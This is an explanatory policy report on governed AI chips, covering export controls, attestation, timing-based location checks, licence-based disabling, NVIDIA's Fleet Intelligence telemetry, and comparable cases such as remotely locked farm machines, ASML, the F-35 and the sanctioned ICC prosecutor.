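# Credible guarantees against remote disabling and data collection on governed AI chips

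## Governed AI chips, their makers and the buyers who worry about them

A governed AI chip is an AI processor with hardware, firmware or software features that let an outside party verify or limit its use after sale. Interest in such chips grew out of export control. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, and US officials have since looked for ways to find out what happens to the chips that American companies sell elsewhere. Foreign buyers worry that these features could let someone in the United States switch off their chips, or that the chips could send out data about their owners. Researchers have proposed several kinds of guarantee against these dangers, but it is unclear whether a government that distrusts the United States has reason to believe any of them.

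### From the designer to the data centre

An AI processor performs many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training and running a neural network. Many people call these chips GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Servers commonly hold eight of them, and training a large model can occupy thousands of servers joined by very fast links. Few companies can make the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, identify Nvidia in design and Taiwan's TSMC in fabrication as supply chain bottlenecks. That concentration gives unusual influence to the issuing state, meaning the government with legal power over the company that designs the chip. At the end of 2026 this is mainly the United States.

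Suppose a cloud company in a third country, on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, buys 10,000 US-designed chips for a new data centre. The chip designer may never deal with this customer. It sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers to distributors or data centres, and the data centre operators rent out computing time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia chips had reached China "from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

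The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Once the servers arrive, it has no reliable way to know where the chips end up, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Exporters check buyers against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can avoid the list by registering a new company. This takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose the company, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In one reported case the paper describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors,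 and then shipped them to China. During the inspection, that site would have looked much like the honest one in the example.

CNAS argues that officials apply licensing rules to everyone because they cannot tell smugglers from legitimate users such as hospitals, and that these broad rules give foreign firms a reason to drop American suppliers altogether. One example of such broad controls is the Commerce Department's statement on 17 November 2026 that it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Governance features are therefore offered to buyers as part of a bargain in which they accept some checking and keep access to the chips. O'Gara and colleagues make this case, suggesting that reliable location reports would let vendors keep selling to third countries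 that might otherwise face a ban.

Knowing a chip's location is not enough for the issuing state, however, because a chip can stay in its rack and still train a model for a Chinese company that rents it over the internet. In November the Commerce Department tried to prevent this with an interim rule on remote access, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* describes. Checking compliance with such a rule requires information about the customers or the chips' work, and either comes much closer to revealing the owner's business secrets than a chip's approximate location does.

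### Firmware, keys and signed reports

When the cloud company switches on its 10,000 chips, each one first runs firmware, the low-level code that sets up the chip's memory, power and links before any customer's program starts. The vendor writes this code and signs it by using a secret number, the signing key, to compute a short string called a signature from the firmware file. Anyone with the matching public key can check this signature, but forging it requires the signing key. Each chip stores the public key, or a fingerprint of it, in circuits that no later command can rewrite, and its start-up code runs only firmware whose signature passes the check. This process, called secure boot, stops thieves and hackers from planting code in the chip, but it also stops the cloud company from repairing or replacing the firmware on chips it owns. Every update has to come from whoever holds the signing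 key.

Each chip receives its own private key during manufacture and keeps it in a protected store. The chip's signing circuits can use the key, but the owner's software cannot read it. The vendor records the matching public key in a certificate so that others can recognise the chip.

Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the code it is running. A server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware, joins it to the random number and signs the two together. The server checks the signature against a certificate and the fingerprint against a list of genuine firmware, both supplied by the vendor. The random number shows that the response is not a recording of an earlier one. A data centre that checks its own chips this way can confirm that they run code the vendor approved, but not what that code does.

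An attestation doesn't include the chip's location, so the server estimates it by timing the chip's signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Congestion can only lengthen the delay, so the method gives a maximum distance, not an exact location. In an example from CNAS, this is enough to confirm that a chip is not in China, provided the servers are in suitable places.

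Telemetry is data on a chip's state and use that is sent to another party. An operator of 10,000 chips wants temperatures, error counts and power draw to find failing machines. An outsider who receives the same figures can estimate how busy the data centre is, and when.

### Mechanisms that report, limit or stop

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by whether a regulator would use them for monitoring, verification or enforcement. A buyer would find it more useful to sort them by what they can do to the owner's chips. Some only report, some limit what the chips can do, and some can stop them from working.

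Reporting mechanisms send evidence out from the chip without affecting its performance. Most governance mechanisms in products at the end of 2026 are of this kind. Secure boot is common, and Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can attest through Fleet Intelligence, the company's data-centre monitoring software, though the older Hopper generation cannot, according to Converge Digest. Counting how much computation a chip has done is further off. Ansari notes that the H100, a Hopper chip, already has counters for arithmetic operations, but they were designed for debugging, and he thinks they would be weak evidence against an owner determined to cheat. No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter existed when he wrote in April 2026. He cites an estimate that leading firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years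 for enough of the new chips to spread.

Limiting mechanisms keep the chip running within bounds that someone else sets. The main proposal restricts how many chips can exchange data at full speed. If the bound were 256 chips, the data centre in the example could still serve thousands of small customers, but it could not join its 10,000 chips to train one very large model. CNAS recommends technical parameters that the exporter can update as AI development changes. The terms of the cloud company's purchase could therefore change after it has paid. Governance limits of this kind have been proposed but not implemented.

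Two designs for stopping a chip recur in the literature. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence, which the owner can load without a network connection. The chip meters its own work and slows down or turns off when it has used up the licence. Withholding the next licence is therefore enough to disable the chip, without sending it a command. In the other design, proposed by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of tiny security blocks are spread across the chip, and each can block essential circuits if there is no valid licence. Ansari calculates that ten thousand blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would use under 1% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Both designs are proposals, as is flexHEG, an open and auditable device beside the processor that would enforce rules agreed by several parties.

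Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A kill switch here means any way for an outside party to stop a chip from working without the owner's consent. Nvidia's statement is the vendor's own assurance. CNAS observes that some chip firms already have a milder form of this control, because they sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely.

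These categories describe what a chip does today, but the holder of the signing key can change that. O'Gara and colleagues note that some governance mechanisms may need only changes to firmware or drivers, with no new hardware. They also mention that reliable location reports would make it possible to deactivate chips in export-controlled countries. Where the hardware allows it, an update could therefore turn a chip that only reports into one that also limits or stops its use. Who can change a chip's functions, and whether anyone else would notice, matters more to a buyer than the current list of functions.

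### Who wants what in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, Congress is still negotiating the Chip Security Act, which would require a means of detecting diversion on exported AI chips and may become part of the annual defence bill. An advocate of AI regulation quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) guessed that the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing was up to 65%. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The company says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for providers that fail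 to comply. Nobody appears to be selling a chip whose controls several governments share.

The vendor wants to sell as widely as the law allows, and it needs both its government and its customers to trust it. These aims conflict, as the industry's statements show. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could carry out the mandates. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

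The issuing state wants to catch diversion and keep its controls enforceable, which does not necessarily require the power to disable chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, values location checks chiefly because they generate leads for inspectors and raise smugglers' costs, and it recommends physical inspections to follow up those leads. If that is the purpose, a reporting mechanism serves it, and the issuing state gives up little by promising not to disable chips. It gives up much more if officials want the chip itself to enforce the rule at sites inspectors cannot enter.

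The buyer, the cloud company in the example, wants chips that keep working and customers who believe their data are private. It may also welcome some checking, because a cheap way to prove that its chips have not moved protects it from suspicion. The buyer state, the government of the country where the chips are installed, has wider worries. If its ministries and banks run on the data centre, foreign control over the chips also gives a foreign government power over those institutions. The buyer state may also have to defend its companies' secrets against the issuing state's intelligence services, which the cloud company cannot do alone. On the American side, CSIS, a Washington think tank, asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether mandatory chip security mechanisms would preserve global trust in US technology.

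A third party might act as an intermediary among these four, running the servers that check chip locations or holding keys and licences that neither side wants the other to hold. CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, operate the location servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This could reassure Americans who doubt that a vendor will report on its own customers, but it would do much less for a buyer state that distrusts BIS itself.

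### Two fears and four reassurances

Buyers fear a sudden shutdown, but also a chip that drops to a tenth of its speed or a licence that arrives late during a trade dispute, either of which would do similar harm. The power to disable chips gives its holder leverage even if nobody ever uses it. Buyers also fear data collection, which could extend from a chip's approximate location to workload and customer records and the contents of the models themselves. CNAS cites the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip as a warning. Its makers offered it as a security product, but it contained a back door through which officials could read private data. Nvidia argues that a hidden entrance also gives hackers a way in.

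Remote disabling and data collection call for different defences. Disconnecting a data centre from the internet would stop most reports from leaving it, but would not keep a chip working after its licence runs out.

Proposals for reassuring buyers fall into four kinds. Minimal disclosure restricts what the chip reports, for instance to the fact that it is outside a prohibited country. This addresses the fear of data collection but does not limit the power to disable the chip. A promise of no kill switch, whether the vendor omits the function or removes it, addresses disabling but leaves data collection unrestricted, and a later signed update could restore the function. Shared or escrowed keys make such an update harder to issue. With a threshold signature, an update or licence takes effect only if, say, five of seven key holders approve it. Under key escrow, a third party holds the keys or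 a stock of signed licences and releases them on agreed conditions. Either arrangement can keep the issuing state from acting alone, but neither can show that the chip has no undisclosed function that works without the keys. An independent audit looks for such functions by having experts whom the buyer trusts examine the design, the code and samples of the chips. The audit covers only the version examined, so each later firmware update needs a new review before the buyer installs it.

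## How a supplier could switch off a chip or learn from it

A promise, a shared key or an audit protects a buyer only against the dangers its designers anticipated, so anyone drafting a guarantee has to start by listing those dangers. American officials have had these worries as buyers. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro recalls that the Biden administration feared China could remotely disable connected cars on US roads and shipping cranes in US ports.

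### Ways to stop a chip

The simplest way to stop a chip is a direct command. A message arrives over the network, the firmware checks its signature, and the chip shuts down. The designer has to build this function in deliberately, and it works only while the chip can receive messages. The owner would notice at once, and so would the vendor's other customers, who would learn that their own chips could be shut down too. This gives the vendor a reason not to use the command.

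A supplier can disable a chip without sending it a message, by letting its licence lapse. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its computing performance. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. In Petrie's harsher design, the security blocks cause faults that make the whole chip useless once the licence expires. Under either design, the chip keeps working for the time left on its licence. If all 10,000 chips in the cloud company's data centre hold 30-day licences, the company has at most 30 days to find a solution after the supplier refuses to renew them.

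Castro illustrates the purpose of such licences with a tech company in India that buys 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and later sells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could then refuse to issue further licences. The refusal would also work against an Indian company that had kept every chip, because the mechanism does not depend on the reason for refusing.

The vendor can also stop a chip with a signed update. Firmware needs regular updates to fix faults and security holes, and the same channel can deliver code that halts the chip or slows it down. The cloud company can check the update's signature, but it usually can't read the compiled code, and the harmful part may not run until a set date. If the company declines the update, it also misses the security fixes. Once the harmful version is installed, secure boot prevents the company from installing its own replacement, and some chips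 also block older versions so that attackers can't reinstall code with known holes.

If a vendor refuses to vouch for a chip in attestation, the chip keeps running but becomes useless to some customers. A bank, for instance, may send its data in encrypted form and release the decryption key only after a server has confirmed what code the chip runs. If the vendor withdraws the chip's certificate, the bank's software withholds the key and the job fails. Some governance proposals go further, such as the "region locking" Ansari describes, which disables functions of a chip whenever nobody can verify its location. This rule could restrict chips belonging to honest owners. CSIS notes that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that large operators rarely run all their chips at once, so a lack of contact from a chip is weak evidence of smuggling.

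Suppliers can also withhold repairs, spare parts and drivers, the programs through which the operating system and AI software use the chip. An installed driver keeps working, but newer AI software may not run on it, and its security holes stay open. Hardware failures add up more slowly. If 5% of the 10,000 chips failed each year and the company could replace none of them, about 9,500 would remain after one year and 8,570 after three. The company could reduce the loss by taking parts from dead servers. Withholding support requires no special function in the chip, and a government can force it with an export ban or sanctions.

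Finally, someone may have put a hidden circuit, or hardware trojan, into the chip during design or manufacture. A particular pattern in ordinary input data could trigger it, so disconnecting the data centre from outside networks would not necessarily prevent an attack. The owner would see no sign beforehand and might mistake the failure for a defect, especially if only some of the chips failed. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. Mentioning such circuits in a guarantee does not show that an inspection could find them.

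### What an outsider could learn

Timing a chip's replies to servers in three cities narrows its location to the area where circles around those cities overlap, which may be hundreds of kilometres wide. This reveals nothing new about a commercial data centre that advertises its address. But if a defence ministry bought its chips through a reseller, the timing might show a foreign intelligence service which part of the country to search by satellite. Catching diversion requires knowing only whether the chip is outside the places where it is prohibited.

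Every signed reply identifies the chip that sent it, so the same servers can count the chips at a site. From the count, an intelligence service can tell how large a model the owner could train, and serial numbers link the chips to the orders they arrived in. A governance check has to account for each chip sold, but it does not require knowing which chips are in the same building. Withholding the count gives only limited protection, though, because the vendor knows how many chips it sold. Ansari also lists other ways to estimate the size of a site, including customs records, electricity use and infrared images of a building's heat.

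Utilisation data is more revealing. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and telemetry shows them running at 40% of that rate for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Together they would have performed 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ operations, or about 3 × 10²⁵. That is three times the threshold above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities". An intelligence service with these figures would know that the data centre had probably trained a large model, and in which weeks.

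A supplier might also be able to tell training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that used power draw, network traffic and similar signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They achieved this in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. A location check needs none of this information, and a rule that limits the size of training runs needs only a total, far less than a minute-by-minute record.

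The cloud company records who its users are in its accounts, not on the chip. "Know your customer" rules can require the company to verify who owns a client firm, who runs it and why it wants the computing power. An intelligence service could use a list of the ministries, banks and arms manufacturers that rent from one data centre to choose targets. The US rule on remote access depends on knowing who the customers are, but export rules about a chip's location do not. Even for remote access, the cloud company need not hand over everything. Under one proposal that Ansari reports, providers would count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

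The most valuable data a supplier could collect are the models, the training data and the questions that customers put to the models. All of these pass through the chip's memory, where malicious firmware or a hidden circuit might copy them. The size of a large model gives its owner some protection. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, and sending it would occupy a link of ten gigabits per second for about 13 minutes, during which an attentive operator could see the traffic. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit inside an ordinary status message, and an intelligence service could use it to read data it had intercepted elsewhere.

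Location checks don't require access to a customer's code or data. Proposals to verify how a developer trained a model involve more sensitive material. In one that Ansari describes, firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model and computes a fingerprint, which can later be used to check whether the developer's account of the training is true without revealing the model. Ansari also cites a judgement that nobody can yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data.

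Data collection and disabling can also reinforce each other. Castro describes a CNAS proposal under which a data centre would have to renew its operating licences periodically and provide evidence about its training runs. An operator that refused to report could lose its licences and, with them, the use of its chips. Any channel that sends reports out could also let an attacker in. CSIS cites the objection that chips that "call home" give hackers a target for surveillance or sabotage.

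### The routes compared

The table lists routes for disabling a chip first, then routes for collecting data. "Without a governance feature" means in an ordinary chip designed without export control in mind.

| Route | Who can use it | Would the owner notice? | How fast it takes effect | Does it exist without a governance feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling: direct command | Holder of the command key, or a government that can give the holder orders | Yes, at once | Seconds, if the chip is online | Only if the designer built it in, for example against theft |
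| Disabling: lapsed licence | Holder of the licence key, by doing nothing | Yes, when the renewal fails to arrive | Days to months, depending on the remaining term | In a mild form, where vendors license extra features |
| Disabling: signed update | Holder of the firmware signing key, once someone installs the update | Sees the update but not its purpose | On installation or on a set date | Yes |
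| Disabling: refusal in attestation | Issuer of the certificates or operator of the checking server | Yes, though it may look like an outage | Minutes to days | Yes, where customers insist on attestation |
| Disabling: withheld drivers, repairs or parts | Vendor, server maker, or a government through sanctions or an export ban | Yes, gradually | Months to years | Yes |
| Disabling: hidden circuit | Whoever planted it and knows the trigger | Not beforehand, and perhaps not afterwards | At once | Yes |
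| Data: location | Operator of the location servers | Yes, if it watches outgoing traffic | One check | Roughly, from the internet address |
| Data: number of chips | Anyone who sees the chips' identities, sales records or heat images | Often not | One round of checks | Yes |
| Data: utilisation | Recipient of telemetry, or an outside observer of power use | Telemetry yes, outside observation no | Continuously | Yes |
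| Data: identity of users | Cloud company, and anyone it must report to | Yes, because it makes the report | At each report | Yes, in the company's accounts |
| Data: content of the work | Holder of the firmware signing key, or whoever planted a hidden circuit | Large transfers probably, small ones hardly | Seconds for a key, minutes or longer for a model | Yes, as a danger in any chip |

Most of the last column reads "yes". A vendor that removed every governance feature from its chips would end the dangers from licences and reduce those from location checks, but the buyer would still depend on the vendor's updates, certificates and parts. A buyer comparing a governed chip with an ordinary one should therefore look at the risk that the governance feature adds. With a licence requirement, for example, a dispute that might have harmed the buyer over several years would harm it within a month.

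### Four cases outside AI chips

In 2022 Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership. They moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. The machines were tracked by GPS to a village there, but the thieves could not start the harvesters because they had been locked remotely. The account rests largely on one unnamed contact in Melitopol. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) adds some support, reporting that Vaderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were also among those stolen, said publicly that the machines had been locked.

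This was a direct command combined with location tracking, used against thieves in the interest of the machines' owner. The same function would also work against a customer in dispute with the manufacturer. DW notes the fear that vehicles could be disabled for any reason, and also describes John Deere's refusal to let owners or independent mechanics modify its software. Whoever holds the machine can try to bypass the lock, however. The contact in Melitopol said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to do so, and some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of the software to get around the repair restrictions.

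The Dutch company ASML is an unusual case because it reportedly reassured governments that it could switch off its chipmaking machines. ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the smallest transistors. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (May 2024) reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML had told Dutch officials it could disable these machines remotely. The full article, carried by TechCentral, describes the shutoff as part of the channel for regular servicing and updates. Nobody was reported to have used it, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

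The same sources said that the machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. An invader who blocked the remote shutoff would therefore gain only a little time, and removing the shutoff would do equally little for an owner who feared ASML or the Dutch government. Some customers have contracts to do part of the routine maintenance themselves, which reduces their dependence on visiting engineers but not on parts. ASML says that it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, but this assurance does not cover the shutoff.

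In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether the United States could disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies. The Joint Program Office, which runs the F-35 programme for the Pentagon, said in a statement that "There is no kill switch," as quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025). Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS agreed that no electronic switch existed, but told the same outlet that the jets would "quickly be hobbled" if the United States cut off maintenance, spare parts and access to its computer networks. She said they could fly without software updates, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down.

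TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* describes how foreign operators of the jet depend on the United States. Many electronic components are sealed for export control reasons, and only designated facilities may repair them. Before a mission, crews load files about enemy air defences through an American-run network, and these files rely on work done in the United States. Most customers are not allowed to test the files independently outside the continental United States. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, says Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the jets and received a final refusal in 2009. Crews also use the network to download the intelligence a jet has gathered, and several countries have built firewalls to protect part of this information. The network thus creates both dangers that worry buyers of AI chips, remote disabling and data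 collection.

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system, and blocked the delivery of jets and parts that Turkey had paid for. There are still reasons to doubt that Washington would use its power over F-35 operators lightly. The defence analyst Justin Bronk argued that countries which also rely on American targeting, communications and munitions have bigger problems than the F-35, and others pointed out that the dependence runs both ways, since large European arms companies earn much of their revenue in the United States. Israel is the only operator to have negotiated its way out of most of its dependence on the United States. It may run its jets outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although TWZ notes that it still needs spare parts from abroad.

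A law can lead a supplier to cut off a customer, perhaps against the supplier's wishes, as happened with an email account at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. On 6 February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Such sanctions forbid American companies to provide technological services to the person named, with a fine of up to $1 million or 20 years in prison for violations, according to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider (Quell 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

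Microsoft disputes the account. It told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", and added: "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." The statement does not make clear who disconnected the official. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also denied that the company had ended services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

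Nobody disputes that an official of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in Europe, lost his Microsoft account after an American sanction, and this matters more to a buyer state than whose decision it was. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told British MPs that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's", according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in the evidence about its dealings with the court and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register.

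The disruption went beyond one mailbox. According to Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading who studies the court's use of technology, uncertainty about what the sanctions forbade slowed the prosecutor's office for some months, although investigations continued. He expected sanctions on the whole court to "bring things to a halt". A supplier afraid of prosecution may also cut off more than the law requires. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a German public company, but Thorne said it was still working with Microsoft afterwards.

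The F-35 office and Microsoft may both have told the truth by their own definitions. A jet without an off switch can still depend on American parts, and a company can keep serving a court while one of the court's officials loses access. Nvidia's statement that its chips have no "kill switches and backdoors" is similarly limited. Read generously, it covers direct commands and hidden circuits, but not future updates, certificate withdrawals or the supply of drivers and parts. A US sanction could block updates, drivers and parts, or lead to the withdrawal of certificates, without making the statement false. The cloud company would learn more by asking how long its 10,000 chips would keep working, and for which customers, if nothing further arrived from the United States.

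## Limiting what a chip reports about its owner

Buyers can limit data collection more easily than remote disabling, because a chip's reports have to leave the buyer's facility and the buyer can monitor outgoing traffic. Export checks also require very little of the data a governed chip could report.

### Finding a chip by timing its answers

A timed location check uses the same exchange of a random number and a signed reply as attestation, with a clock added. The server, which engineers call a landmark, stands in a known place and measures the time between sending the number and receiving the signature. If the round trip took a time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no farther away than

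d = v × t / 2

because the signal covered the distance twice. With v at 200 kilometres per millisecond for fibre, a 10-millisecond round trip gives the 1,000-kilometre limit mentioned earlier.

The time t also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If no chip of that model can sign in less than 2 milliseconds, the signal in a 10-millisecond reply travelled for at most 8, and the server can shrink the radius to 800 kilometres. Every millisecond subtracted wrongly would make the circle 100 kilometres too small. A safe limit also has to allow for links faster than ordinary fibre. Radio waves and light in hollow fibres travel at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would put the limit for a 10-millisecond reply at 1,500 kilometres if no signing time is subtracted.

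An extra 5 milliseconds of congestion widens the circle of possible locations to 1,500 kilometres at fibre speed, so servers repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time. An owner who deliberately slows the replies can make a near chip look as if it might be far away, but cannot make a distant chip look near. An inspector would also have reason to ask why a chip that used to answer in 4 milliseconds now takes 30.

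A loose bound on a chip's location is often enough to rule out a country. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southern island province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply that reaches a Singapore server within 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland even at the higher signal speed. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that such tracking would give a general, country-level location, which is still far more than BIS has now. Servers closer to the chips give a tighter bound, but CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is too coarse to distinguish two data centres in one city.

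The method fails if a smuggler copies the chip's key, because he could load it onto an ordinary computer near the server, let that computer answer, and ship the chip to China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. The proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A buyer would have mixed feelings about this approach, because nobody can replace a physical fingerprint.

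Each reply gives the server the chip's distance, identity and network address, and shows that the chip is switched on. If the reply includes attestation, it also gives the firmware version. A single reply is harmless, but a server that queries 10,000 chips every hour collects 240,000 records a day, from which an analyst could work out when machines arrived, failed or moved to another hall.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

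NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the main working example. A small background program, called an agent, runs on each server and sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA operates. The customer views its own machines through NVIDIA's portal, so NVIDIA's servers receive the readings before the customer sees them.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the fields and gives a maintenance reason for each. It divides them into descriptions of the machine, which the agent sends once or when they change, and readings, which it sends repeatedly. The last column of this table adds what an outsider could infer from the same data.

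| Fields | Reason NVIDIA gives | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Public network address | Tracing and auditing outside access | The internet provider, often the country, sometimes the city |
| Serial number and unique ID of each GPU | Warranty, returns, inventory | The order a chip came from, and the number of chips on the site |
| Host names, private addresses, hardware addresses of network ports | Identifying machines, mapping the network | The internal network layout, and a customer's name if the operator puts it in host names |
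| Utilisation, power draw, cumulative energy | Capacity planning, cost accounting | How busy the data centre is, and roughly how much computation it has done |
| Activity of the arithmetic units by number format, traffic between GPUs | Tuning performance | Whether the work resembles training a model or serving one |
| Serial numbers, size and used space of disks | Inventory, storage alerts | How much data the site holds and how fast it grows |

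The fifth row matters most to a company that wants to keep its work secret. NVIDIA links integer arithmetic to inference with compressed models, and traffic between GPUs to jobs that run on many chips. NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which would exclude customers' models, code and prompts.

The receiver can also learn things that no field contains, for instance by timing the agent's messages. A list of what the agent sends would not show this. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese news item based on The Register, reports that Fleet Intelligence uses network delay, among other measurements, to confirm where a server is. Customers may also supply a location themselves by grouping their machines into "compute zones" that correspond to a physical site.

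In its general-release announcement, NVIDIA calls the agent "read-only" and says it will not change the host machine's configuration. A program that only reads cannot switch anything off, but NVIDIA's description does not limit how much the agent reads. The description also applies only to the current version. The commands in NVIDIA's *Usage* guide start the agent with administrator rights, so the operating system would not prevent a later version from altering settings.

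The agent's code gives the buyer a firmer assurance because it is public under the Apache licence, so anyone can read, change and build it. A cloud company can know what the agent does if its engineers review the code of each version and compile it themselves. The public code does not cover the chip's firmware or NVIDIA's own service, and it does not show who sees the data after NVIDIA receives them. The licence lets a customer remove data fields from the agent, but NVIDIA could refuse to accept the modified version as proof of compliance. NVIDIA also says it will gather "anonymous signals and other metadata" about faults across all customers to improve its failure predictions. Customers cannot inspect the processing that determines how anonymous these are.

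For attestation, the agent forwards the chip's signed report, daily or on demand, to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA thus decides the result, in addition to supplying the chip, the certificate and the list of genuine firmware. An American auditor can use a pass to confirm that the chip is genuine, but a suspicious buyer learns only what it already assumed, that the chip runs NVIDIA's code.

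Hopper chips cannot attest through Fleet Intelligence, so their identity rests on serial numbers that ordinary software reports and a capable smuggler could fake. The limitation may lie in Fleet Intelligence rather than in the chips. James Petrie, the researcher behind the security-block design, told Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the processors already contain the key that location tracking needs. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, reports working prototypes on the H100, a Hopper chip. It also argues that a location check adds little because chips already transmit extensive data on temperature and power. That is a fair point about customers whose monitoring software reports to the vendor, but a data centre that keeps its monitoring in house sends no such data,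 so the check would create a new channel for data leaving the site.

### From option to requirement in a year

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced the software as "an opt-in, customer-installed service" whose data the customer would manage and customise. It repeated that its GPUs have no kill switches or back doors, and added that they have no "hardware tracking technology". NVIDIA made the software generally available for free in spring 2026, after trials with cloud companies including Lambda and IREN.

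By November 2026 the terms had changed in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people, says computing providers there had to enrol to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, a status that brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Other customers could still decline, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software. NVIDIA had not clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

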